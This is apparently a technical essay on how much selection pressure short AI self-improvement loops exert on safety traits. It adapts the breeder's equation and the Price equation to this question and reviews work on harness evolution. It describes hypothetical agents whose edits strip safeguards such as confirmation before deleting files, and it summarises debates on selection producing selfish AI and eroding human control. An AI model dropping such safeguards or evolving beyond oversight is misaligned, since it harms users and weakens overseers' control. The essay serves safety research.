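# How much selection pressure short self-improvement loops can exert on safety traits

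## What a self-improvement loop selects, and the terms used to measure it

A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to an AI agent, scores the changed versions and keeps some of them. An agent here is a language model together with its *harness*: the prompts, notes, tools and code that let the model work on files, websites and other software. Most of the loops described below change only the harness. A *run* is one complete execution of a loop, from the starting agent to the last generation. Runs are usually short, lasting from a few generations to a few dozen, with a handful of changed versions in each generation.

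Developers build these loops to raise task scores. An agent's *safety traits* are measurable behaviours, such as how often it takes unsafe actions on a fixed set of test cases. A loop can change these traits even if it never scores them. For example, an edit may make an agent faster by removing the confirmation step before it deletes files, and the loop may keep the edit because of the speed gain.

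Animal and plant breeders have long dealt with the same problem. A breeder who keeps the heaviest animals may also change the herd's fertility and temperament, by a lot or hardly at all. Quantitative genetics, the mathematics of breeding, provides a way to calculate the size of these changes. For example, a loop might keep one parent, write 8 changed versions per generation and run for 10 generations. Its agents take unsafe actions in 10% of test cases on average, and the true rates of the versions within one generation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Whether ten rounds of keeping the best scorer could raise that 10% to 20%, or only to about 11%, depends on a few quantities that breeders learned to measure and on how the loop works.

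### One generation, step by step

In each generation, the loop proposes changes, scores them and keeps the best. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on harness evolution, describes the version that most methods share. The current agent works through a set of tasks. The loop condenses the records of those attempts into feedback, and a language model, the *proposer*, reads the feedback and writes several changed harnesses, called *candidates*. The loop runs every candidate on the same tasks, a verifier gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, and the best candidate becomes the next parent. The verifier may be a suite of software tests or a second language model acting as judge. In breeding terms, the proposer is the source of mutation, and the verifier's score is the measurement a breeder would use to select.

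Real loops add rules about when a candidate may replace the current version. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a loop small enough to follow in full. The current harness runs four times on each of 48 development tasks. A proposal model, Kimi K3, receives the scores, some failure counts and the worst cases, and returns two candidate edits, each with a condition for undoing it. Both candidates then get four attempts per task. The loop rejects a candidate if its mean score falls by more than 0.02, if its rate of "healthy" runs falls by 0.05, or if it more often submits nothing or repeats the same call. The loop keeps the better of the accepted candidates and measures it again before the next round.

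A rule of this kind is an *acceptance gate*. Two things about this one matter for safety: it tolerates a small drop, so a candidate slightly worse than its parent can pass, and none of the house rules is about unsafe actions. The loop produced 26 candidates over 13 rounds with the smaller of two models and 10 candidates over 5 rounds with the larger, so the 80 candidates in the running example are a fairly generous allowance by comparison.

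Self-improvement loops differ in which model proposes the changes. In some, a capable coding agent diagnoses and repairs its own harness, while others use a separate coding model. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a framework paper on such systems, a separate model is necessary when the agent is small or specialised.

### One parent, a population or an archive

The simplest loops have a single parent. Each round replaces that parent with its best child and discards the other children, so every later agent descends from the winner and inherits whatever traits it happens to have, good or bad. Both loops just described and the running example work this way.

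A loop can instead keep a population of agents and carry some of them over from each generation to the next. It might hold 20 agents, score them all, keep the best 5 and replace the rest with changed copies of those 5. Genetic algorithms, which date back to the 1960s, work this way. An agent with a middling score can last for several generations, along with any safeguard it has.

A loop with an archive discards much less, because it stores its agents and may return to an old one as the parent of a new one. As the philosopher Boudry describes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding system, picks an agent from such an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on coding benchmarks. A loop with an archive can recover from a bad change that would be permanent in a single-parent loop, if its scoring or sampling leads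 it back to an agent from before the change.

What descendants inherit depends more on which parts a loop may edit than on which of these forms it takes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the changeable parts into the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and the architecture that connects them. In the small single-parent loop above, a child inherits prompt files, policy parameters, tools and the middleware between them, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. A population of prompts passes on only text, and an archive of coding agents passes on each agent's whole program. Other loops do change the weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) distinguishes methods that carry an agent's state in its harness from methods that update the weights by further training, for instance by reinforcement learning.

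Memory is an awkward case because a file of notes may pass intact from parent to child and still have no effect if the child never opens it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as part of self-evolution only when the agent later reuses it. A measurement of inheritance must likewise check whether the behaviour reappears in the child, since a copied file doesn't prove that it does.

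The proposer usually stays fixed too, but not always. In Xu's (2026) *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the same frozen model solves the tasks and then, running on the same harness, rewrites that harness. *VERSE* (2026) describes an optimizer that updates its own prompts, skills and notes after each round while it edits another agent. In such systems the source of new variation is heritable, roughly as if a mutation could change what kinds of mutation came next.

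### Four agents and the breeder's equation

Breeding terms are easiest to learn from an example small enough to check by hand. The four made-up agents below come from one generation of a loop that keeps the two best scorers and gives each two children.

| Agent | Task score | Unsafe actions | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 7% | 0 |
| B | 54 | 11% | 0 |
| C | 58 | 9% | 2 |
| D | 62 | 13% | 2 |

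*Variation* is the spread among candidates. The four scores average 56, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If all four agents had scored 56, the loop could not have used the scores to choose among them.

The *selection differential*, S, is the mean of the selected candidates minus the mean of all candidates. C and D average 60, so S is 4 points. The *selection intensity* is S divided by the standard deviation, here about 0.9. A loop that kept only D would have a differential of 6 points and an intensity of about 1.3. Intensity has no units, so it can be used to compare a loop scored on coding tests with one scored by a judge. It depends on how many candidates the loop makes and how many it keeps.

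*Heritability*, written h², is the share of a measured difference between parents that reappears in their descendants. The symbol h² stands for the heritability itself, and the square is there only for historical reasons. Suppose h² is 0.5 for the task score. D scored 62, six points above average, but perhaps three of those points were luck on the day of the test, in which case D's children inherit an agent whose true score is 59.

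The *response*, R, is the change in the mean that selection causes from one generation to the next, and the breeder's equation gives it:

R = h²S

For the four agents, R = 0.5 × 4 = 2. The selected parents were 4 points above average, so their children should average 2 points above it, or 58. Reporting the parents' mean of 60 as the loop's result would overstate its progress because that score includes luck.

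Two further terms describe change that the score does not cause. *Drift* is random change that arises because few parents leave descendants. If C and D tied for a single place and a coin toss decided between them, the next parent would have an unsafe-action rate of either 9% or 13%. The *effective population size* is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. A loop that makes 8 candidates and keeps 1 has an effective size of 1. An archive of 50 agents in which 5 produce all the children, in equal shares, drifts about as fast as a population of 5.

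The selected agents, C and D, average 11% unsafe actions against 10% for the whole group, a differential of +1 percentage point. The loop chose them for their scores, and R = h²S holds only for the trait on which the loop selects, so multiplying this differential by the heritability of the unsafe-action rate does not give the response in that rate. A trait the loop does not select on shows a *correlated response*. Its size depends on the *genetic correlation*, which is how closely the real, inherited values of the two traits vary together across candidates. If that correlation is zero, selection on the score gives the safety trait no expected push in either direction, however hard the loop selects.

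### The Price equation

The breeder's equation predicts. The Price equation, which George Price derived while working in London, keeps accounts, and it covers every trait, selected or not. Let z be an agent's trait value, w its number of children, and Δz the difference between its children's average and its own value. Bars mark averages over the parents' generation, and E means "average of". Then the change in the mean trait is

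Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The derivation starts with the next generation's mean, which is the average of the children's values with each parent counted once per child, E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean z̄ turns the part containing z into the covariance of trait and reproduction. The part containing Δz is the average change in transmission.

The equation can be applied to the unsafe actions in the table. If C's two children average 10% and D's two average 13%, the new generation averages 11.5%, a rise of 1.5 points. Since the average number of children is 1, the covariance term is (2 × 9 + 2 × 13)/4 − 10 = +1. C's children are 1 point above C on average and D's children average the same as D, so the transmission term is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0)/4 = +0.5. The two terms add up to the 1.5-point rise.

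C and D together have an above-average rate of unsafe actions. If some of that excess was measurement error, their children should fall back towards 10% and the transmission term should be negative. Instead, it was positive by half a point. Either this was chance or the proposer's edits tend to raise the unsafe-action rate whichever parent they start from. This tendency is called *proposal bias*, and its equivalent in biology is mutation bias. A loop with strong proposal bias can become less safe even when its selection step has no effect on the trait, and only a calculation that separates the selection and transmission terms will show this.

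The equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers. It forecasts nothing by itself, because the next generation's covariance has to be measured separately. The covariance term also doesn't distinguish causes from accidents. With four agents, +1 could easily be luck, in which case it is drift and will not recur.

The Price equation reduces to the breeder's equation if children's expected values lie on a straight line of slope h² against their parents' values and nothing pushes all the children in one direction. The task scores in the table fit both assumptions. The covariance term is 4, which equals S. C's children should average 57, one point below C, and D's should average 59, three below D, so the transmission term is −2. The response is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

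Evolutionary biologists also use the equation to decide when natural selection occurs. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. These correspond to the variance of z, the slope of w on z, and heritability. The covariance of w and z equals the variance times the slope, so when each agent leaves one child on average, the response is heritability × slope × variance. For the scores that is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20, which is again 2. If any factor is zero, selection produces no response. But a loop can satisfy all three conditions with factors so small that ten generations of selection produce no visible change.

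### Where the analogy strains

The largest difference from biological evolution is that the proposer does not vary agents at random. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a loop that finds recurring failures in the agent's records, writes small edits aimed at them, and accepts an edit only if regression tests show that it has not broken something that used to work. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, every final harness beat its starting point, including on tasks held out from the loop. Random mutation would not achieve this in so few attempts. But directed variation does not always help. When *VERSE* first let an optimizer revise itself, the optimizer filled its own harness with lessons it had never tried out, and none of the following rounds beat the starting harness on validation tasks. In Xu's experiments, two stronger models evolved harnesses that gained about 5 points on tasks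 like those used in the loop, while a weaker model's harness ended up scoring below the 49-line harness it had started from.

The Price equation still holds here because it applies whatever the source of variation, but the source does affect how much each of its two terms contributes. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* argues that intelligent designers direct both variation and selection in technology, and that the direction of selection matters more. That seems right for long breeding programmes. The reverse may be true for a loop that chooses between two candidates a round, because there is almost nothing to select from, while the proposer's habits affect every edit. Even eight candidates may contain only three distinct ideas if one proposer wrote them all from the same set of failures, so the number of candidates can overstate the real variation.

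Agents in these loops are copied from a single parent. In sexual species, each parent passes on half its genes and the shuffling breaks up favourable combinations, so breeders use "narrow-sense" heritability, the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes added together. A copied harness keeps its combinations intact, and everything in it counts towards inheritance. This makes faithful transmission easier, but it also means that a useful edit and a harmful one in the same harness are passed on together. In cattle, later crosses may separate a useful gene from a harmful one, but in a single-parent loop the harmful edit stays until the proposer identifies and removes it.

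The term "generation" is ambiguous when a loop keeps an archive of agents. If the sixtieth agent descends from the third, the change "from one generation to the next" could mean the change from parent to child, from the fifty-ninth agent to the sixtieth, or in the average of everything stored. These three changes can have different signs. The comparison between parent and child is the one that fits the equations. The ambiguity increases when a proposer edits one agent while borrowing an idea from another's records, because the child then has in effect two sources. Boudry and Friederich discuss this as horizontal transmission, which also occurs in bacteria, and note that it tangles the lines of descent on which selection works.

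Finally, edits interact. The breeder's equation works best when a trait is the sum of many small influences, as with body weight in cattle. The harness that seeded the loop in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* had seven named parts: a state ledger, an exit gate, a checkpoint midway through the task and four hard blocks. Removing one of them is a large change, and its effect may also depend on the other parts. For example, a retry rule may help an agent that has an exit gate but trap an agent without one in an endless loop. The unsafe-action rate may therefore stay flat for six generations and rise sharply in the seventh. The equations still describe the average over many runs, but they predict individual runs less well.

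### Natural selection or domestication

Interest in how strongly selection acts on AI comes largely from an argument about its effects. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish here means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. The selection pressure comes from competition between companies and between states. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better, and developers will copy it more. The argument relies heavily on Lewontin's conditions. Since AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, Hendrycks concludes that evolution is assured and that "this leaves only a question of evolutionary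 pressure's intensity".

The paper lists what would make selection pressure intense (rapid adaptation, many varied AIs, and fierce competition) and notes that the number of generations matters, not the years they take. It doesn't estimate the change per generation.

Boudry and Friederich (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. The conditions are minimal, and dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich attribute selfishness to *blind* selection, in which no one controls reproduction, and note that so far people control which AI systems get copied. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without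 supervision would be a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They warn about breeder scenarios too. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers will breed AI for cognitive capacity, which "may erode control and weaken the alignment", according to a figure caption reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

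In breeders' terms, that is a claim about a correlated response, in which selecting for capability also reduces controllability. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This amounts to a claim that the genetic correlation is near zero. Chess programs are a fair counterexample to any law that capability always reduces control, but they are weak evidence about agents that can run commands and edit their own instructions, because a chess program cannot take unsafe actions. Neither side offers a measured correlation.

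In July 2026 the journal published a letter by Boudry together with a response. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because evaluators see only outward behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders relied on outward behaviour for millennia. Both points stand, and the arithmetic of a short loop shows how they are compatible. If a loop makes 192 attempts per candidate (48 tasks, four times each), a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2% chance of appearing. The loop can hardly select against such a failure or directly for it, so the failure would have to spread by drift, through proposal bias or through a link to something that does affect the score.

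The reply's title calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition", but part of its case for urgency is that Hendrycks and its writers arrived at the same intuition. Rana and Singh (2026) propose firmer criteria in a second letter that month, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want regulators to check an agent system for five properties: it can create new instances; its prompts, tools or code persist heritably; it has mechanisms of variation; selection pressures act on it; and it has access to an outside environment. They also want developers to keep lineage records, which any estimate of heritability would need. But the five properties closely resemble Lewontin's conditions and share their weakness, because they establish that a loop can evolve without showing whether it will move by a tenth of a point or ten points.

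Selection between language models can be modeled with explicit quantities, and the assumptions can be written down and tested. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, does this for heredity, variation and selection, and checks parts of the theory on very small transformers. The paper concerns how models represent the world and has no bearing on unsafe actions.

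A self-improvement loop on a developer's server falls between selective breeding and wild evolution. It is like breeding in that people choose the benchmark, but if the benchmark leaves out safety, nobody is selecting for or against the safety trait. The closest equivalent in farming is what Darwin called unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich give the example of bred potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry doubts that "sandboxed self-improvement loops" produce dangerous traits, and holds that a drive for dominance would need either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be right about a drive for dominance, but a gradual rise in the unsafe-action rate from 10% to 14% needs no such drive and perhaps not many generations. Whether ten generations are enough depends first on how much of the 2-point spread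 between candidates their descendants inherit.

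## Measuring how much of a safety trait is inherited

The heritability of a copied agent's trait is the product of two quantities that an experimenter can estimate separately. *Reliability* is the share of measured variance among candidates that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. *Transmission* is the share of a parent's real deviation from the average that its descendants keep. To estimate both, the experimenter tests every candidate repeatedly on a fixed set of cases, separates real differences from sampling error, and regresses the children's results on their parents'.

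### Choosing the trait and the test cases

The trait needs a definition that applies in the same way to every agent. For example, "deletes a file that the user did not mention, without asking first" is specific enough, while "careless with files" is too vague. The trait's value is the share of test cases in which the agent does this. Every agent should take the same test cases, since one might otherwise look safer only because its cases were easier.

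The loop must have no access to these cases, because the experiment is meant to study a loop that ignores safety. A proposer that read the transcripts could tailor its edits to the cases, and including the cases in the score would make the loop select on safety directly.

A single rate also averages over situations in which an agent may behave quite differently. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrows the biological term "reaction norm" for the pattern of one agent's successes and failures across tasks. For example, an agent that always asks before deleting files on a test server may not ask on a customer's server. An experimenter who cares about both situations should define a separate trait for each.

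With a fixed budget of attempts, it is better to use many cases with few attempts each than the reverse, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows. Suppose a test has m cases with k attempts at each. The variance of the average result is then

(variance between cases)/m + (variance between attempts at the same case)/(mk)

The budget fixes mk, so extra attempts at the same case leave the second term unchanged and enlarge the first. A few repeats are still needed to measure how erratic the agents are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* also reports an intraclass correlation, a common measure of consistency, but its version compares easy tasks with hard ones. A benchmark could score well on it and still fail to distinguish eight similar candidates.

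### Separating real differences from sampling error

If an agent's true unsafe-action rate is p, and the experimenter tests it on n independent cases, the measured rate has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. In the running example, p is 10%. With 100 cases the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The real standard deviation among candidates is only 2 points. Squaring both gives the reliability:

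reliability = real variance/(real variance + sampling variance) = 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 0.31

So more than two thirds of the variance in a 100-case test is luck. More cases help, but slowly.

| Test cases per candidate | Sampling error (standard deviation) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.31 |
| 225 | 2.0 points | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 0.90 |

Nobody knows the real standard deviation in advance, so the experimenter has to estimate the real variance, by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates, and take its square root. With 100 cases, the eight measured rates should have a variance of about 13 (in squared percentage points), of which 9 is due to sampling, leaving 4. But a variance calculated from eight candidates has a standard error of about half its own size, so the estimate is 4 give or take 7. Pooling the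 variances within all ten generations reduces the error to 2, and using 1,000 cases as well reduces it to 0.8.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) does this subtraction for task scores, using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The system evaluated each agent only once, so the logs contain no direct measure of noise. The paper instead estimates noise from another run, in which every working child replaced its parent and the changes had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the edits in that run had no effect, all of that variation was noise, and the real spread in the main run was √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points.

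That noise is smaller than the sampling formula predicts. If every attempt were an independent draw, two evaluations on about 60 tasks at a 20% success rate should differ with a standard deviation of about 7 points. They differed less because parent and child took the same tasks, many of which an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. When candidates take the same cases once each, p(1 − p)/n is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the error variance. Running every candidate through the whole test twice provides a direct check, because the correlation between the two sets of results estimates the reliability of one run.

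Single attempts can be very unreliable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested agents in hundreds of configurations on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so a single attempt had a reliability of 0.46. Averaging four independent attempts would raise it to about 0.77. Reliability should be lower in a loop whose candidates differ by one small edit, because these configurations differed in model size and in how much the agent knew about the task.

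### Regressing children on parents

Reliability concerns a single generation. To find out how much of the trait the next generation inherits, the experimenter plots each child's measured rate against its parent's and takes the slope of the best-fitting line.

The slope equals reliability times transmission. Write G for the parent's true deviation from the average and e for its measurement error, so that its measured deviation is G + e. The child's true deviation is tG + b + m, where t is transmission, b is the proposal bias and m is the random effect of the new edits. The child's measured deviation adds an error of its own, e′. The slope is the covariance of the two measured deviations divided by the variance of the parents':

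slope = t × Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(e)) = transmission × reliability

The bias b shifts all the children by the same amount, so it raises the line without changing its slope. The terms m and e′ scatter the points around the line, but they don't change the slope either, as long as they are unrelated to the parent's measured rate. Breeders who plot offspring against one parent must double the slope to get the heritability, because the other parent supplies half the genes. With copied agents, the slope is already the heritability.

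Suppose transmission is 0.9 and a candidate measures 14% on 100 cases, 4 points above average. Only 31% of that excess is real, so the candidate's true rate is probably about 11.2%, and its children should average about 11.1%. If it had measured 14% on 1,000 cases, its children should average about 12.9%. The heritability is 0.28 with the 100-case test and 0.73 with the 1,000-case test.

A single-parent loop can't produce this plot because only one candidate per generation has children, so the experimenter needs a separate experiment in which the proposer writes children for every candidate, including the losers. With 40 parent-child pairs and 1,000 test cases per candidate, the standard error of the slope is about 0.11, and dividing by the reliability gives a transmission of 0.9 ± 0.13. With only 100 cases per candidate, the estimate is 0.9 ± 0.5, which is nearly useless. The longer test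 takes 80,000 attempts, so it makes sense to do it once, carefully, before a long series of runs.

Three mistakes can distort the slope:

- If the plot mixes generations while the average rate is rising, late parents and late children will both have high rates, and the slope will be too steep. Each parent should be compared with others of its own generation.
- If parent and child take the same cases, the slope includes quirks that matter only in those cases. Testing parents on one half and children on the other avoids this.
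- Agents from one run are relatives. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* deals with this by using one value per run, so that each of its conditions contributes ten data points although it contains 20 agents and 25 rounds per run.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that heredity makes the agents within a run highly correlated. Forty parents from one run are therefore weaker evidence than forty parents from ten runs.

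### Noise in the score and noise in the safety test

The task score also has a reliability. Suppose the candidates' true success rates are around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the loop scores each candidate on 100 tasks. The sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/100, or 25 squared percentage points, and the variance in true success rates is about 11. The reliability is therefore 11/(11 + 25), or about 0.30.

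By coincidence, this is almost the same as the 0.31 for the 100-case safety test, but the two have different consequences. The loop chooses parents by their measured scores. If the winner leads the average by 10 points, about 3 of those points are real and the rest are luck, which also inflates the winner's reported score. Noise in the score therefore weakens selection, both on the score and on any trait that varies with it.

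Noise in the safety test has no effect on the loop, because the loop doesn't use that test. Replacing 100 cases with 1,000 raises the heritability of the unsafe-action rate from 0.28 to 0.73, even though the agents are the same. The rate will move just as far with either test, but the movement is harder to detect with the shorter one. A heritability of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that selection can hardly move the trait. Predicting the movement requires the real standard deviation of the safety trait, its transmission, and the reliability of the score rather than of the safety test. If the loop's acceptance gate includes the safety test, however, noise in that test does affect which candidates the loop keeps.

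### Rates near zero

A rate can't fall below zero, so the same edit has a smaller visible effect on an agent that is already nearly safe. For example, an edit that multiplies the odds of an unsafe action by 1.65 raises a 10% rate to 15.5%, but a 1% rate only to 1.6%. The first change would seem large and the second trivial if measured in percentage points.

Both changes are steps of 0.5 on the *logit* scale, where the logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). In the running example, a standard deviation of 2 points around 10% is about 0.22 on the logit scale. If the candidates had the same logit spread around an average of 1%, their real rates would differ with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. A test of 1,000 cases would then have a reliability of about 0.33, down from 0.82, and getting back to 0.82 would take about 9,000 cases. The logit scale lets us compare an early generation with a high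 rate to a late one with a low rate, but it doesn't add any information.

Breeders often use a *threshold* scale for traits that an animal either has or lacks, such as an extra toe. They assume that an underlying tendency varies continuously and that the trait appears when the tendency exceeds some threshold. For an agent, the tendency varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the agent acts unsafely when the tendency exceeds the threshold. If an agent acts unsafely in 10% of cases, its average tendency is 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold, and if it does so in 1% of cases, the average is 2.33 below. The results are usually close to those on the logit scale.

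Converting each measured rate directly to either scale does not work, because a measured rate can be zero and the logit of zero is minus infinity. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no unsafe actions in 100 cases. It is better to fit a logistic regression to the raw counts, with a separate effect for each candidate. Heritability on the logit scale also differs from heritability in percentage points, so a report should state which it gives.

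### Evidence on transmission

The simplest way to test how much copied agents pass on is to track a change that has no effect. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a genome, a program that a sandbox runs to train the next model. The first version produced 20 offspring in each of three generations, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, because almost any change to the code broke it. Hintze then added comments that the program copies but never executes. In one viable mutant, a comment read "evs." where the original had "ever". All 20 of the mutant's children inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

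All 40 copies kept that mutation, although a sample of 40 can't rule out a loss rate of up to about 7% per copy. A longer lineage gives a tighter estimate. It carried 100 lines of facts that selection ignored, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps, or roughly one line in a thousand per step. At that rate, ten generations would change about 1% of the lines.

But an intact copy doesn't guarantee the behaviour. A model that Hintze trained only on its own genome copied all 100 facts perfectly but couldn't answer any questions about them. In another experiment, a new model was trained on the output of a 0.6-billion-parameter parent. After 2 billion tokens, the child could pass on the genome almost exactly, but on standard benchmarks it beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Transmission can evidently be near 1 for one trait and far lower for another in the same child.

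Most self-improvement loops copy files exactly, so they lose content only when the proposer rewrites something. In one of Rong He's experiments, a small model revised its own sheet of instructions, which included a line on the length and format of answers. When the sheet contained planted errors, the model mostly patched the rule it suspected, and 24 of 28 revisions kept the format line word for word. When the sheet was clean, the model usually rewrote all of it, and only 9 of 27 revisions kept the line. The sheet with errors also had a rule that the model never followed. That rule survived 27 of 28 revisions in which the model saw a specific failure, but none of the four in which it saw no evidence. A safeguard that doesn't affect the score is in much the same position, so its survival may depend on whether the proposer patches single rules or rewrites the whole file.

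Some real differences are also too fragile to be inherited. Rong He changed only the whitespace in a set of instructions, and one model's accuracy changed by −1.7 to +4.2 points. A retest could confirm such a difference, but the next edit to the same text might well remove it.

Inherited notes can affect a child only if it reads them. In *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves solutions to coding problems, children received an archive of their parent's files. The archive clearly helped: children did worse than their parent in 6.4% of comparisons, whereas 82.2% of agents starting from scratch did worse than the leading agent they challenged. But over the run the typical archive grew from 105 to 308 text files, while each child consulted it about as often, so a safety note in an old file may become less and less likely to be read.

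Rong He has a direct estimate for task scores. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench, the slope of children's scores on their parents' was 0.65. Reliability can't exceed 1, so this implies a transmission of at least 0.65. A separate regression of the child's improvement on half the tasks against the parent's quality on the other half had a slope of −0.15, meaning that better parents had children that improved slightly less. Together, the two slopes fit a transmission and a reliability of about 0.8 each. These estimates are rough because the interval around the second slope runs from −0.35 to +0.02.

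*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because it argues that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to what its lineage will achieve. The version published in 2026 correlates each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Wang and colleagues' own method rates an agent by the pooled results of its descendants. These ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, after that descendant's own branch was left out to keep the comparison fair.

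These correlations concern an agent's best descendant, perhaps many generations later, rather than its average child, so they are not heritabilities. An agent with thirty descendants has more chances of producing an outstanding one than an agent with two, regardless of what it passes on. A correlation of 0.3 with the best descendant is therefore compatible with a parent-to-child transmission of 0.8.

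The same caution applies to two other results. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that searches for training algorithms. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents, the lower-scoring parent had the higher-scoring best descendant, about what chance would produce. But the system had already discarded all but three parents per round, and the survivors may have differed little. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared four pools of four parents, and the best-scoring parent in a pool never had the children that improved most. Improvement is the wrong measure of inheritance, however, because if part of a parent's high score is luck, its children will tend to score lower even if they inherit everything that wasn't luck.

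None of these experiments measured unsafe actions. They make high transmission plausible for a safety trait that depends on a few lines of text that the proposer doesn't change, but the actual transmission has to be measured in the loop in question.

### Why the estimate doesn't carry over

A heritability estimate applies only to the population and test it came from. If the candidates' real standard deviation were 4 points instead of 2, the reliability of the 100-case test would rise from 0.31 to 0.64, even with the same test and the same copying. That spread depends heavily on the loop. Rong He calculated a real spread of 6.4 points for a run in which agents edited themselves. The same subtraction gives about 6 points for a run with a fixed editor, and the run without an archive had at most 3.3.

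A small change to the proposer can alter transmission too. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared loops that edit the current best version with loops that return to the original version every round. Across seven tasks, building on the current best added 24 percentage points of accuracy on held-out tests. But on a task of sorting bank customers' questions, building on the current best at first helped little, because the proposer failed to write down the category names that appeared in its feedback. Adding a sentence that told it to copy such facts into the prompt raised accuracy from 37% to 86%. On a translation task, where the prompt already contained the categories, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points.

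Inheritance has to be measured again when the model changes, even if every file stays the same. Rong He gave two small models the same bad rule, to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. The rule cut one model's accuracy from 90% to 10% and the other's from 57% to 13%. The effect of an inherited instruction depends on the model's tendency to follow it, and this must also be true of an instruction to ask before deleting files.

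Heritability can be zero even when every child inherits the trait. If all eight candidates ask before deleting files, their children will ask too, but the habit's heritability is zero because the candidates don't differ in it, and selection can't act on it. Once the proposer removes the confirmation step from one candidate, the candidates differ and the earlier estimate no longer applies.

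## Calculating how far selection can move a safety trait

The breeder's equation multiplies heritability by the selection differential. A developer can calculate the expected selection differential before the loop runs, mainly from how many candidates the loop generates and how many it keeps. Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen applied the equation to genetic algorithms in *Predictive Models for the Breeder Genetic Algorithm* (1993), and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adapts it to loops built on language models.

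### Selection intensity

Suppose the measured scores of K candidates are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is below x only if all K scores are, and the probability of that is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best score. Its expected value is the selection intensity, i:

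i = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) also gives the integral for every other rank. With two candidates, the integral isn't needed, because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected average is 0 and the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so i is about 0.56.

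| Candidates per generation (K) | Selection intensity | Most bits per choice (log₂ K) | Total intensity from 80 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4 | 8.8 |

Doubling the number of candidates, K, from 8 to 16 raises the selection intensity by only 0.34. The second eight contain the best candidate half the time, and when they do, it usually beats the best of the first eight by a small margin because very high scores are rare. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an intensity of only about 4.9 even for a million candidates.

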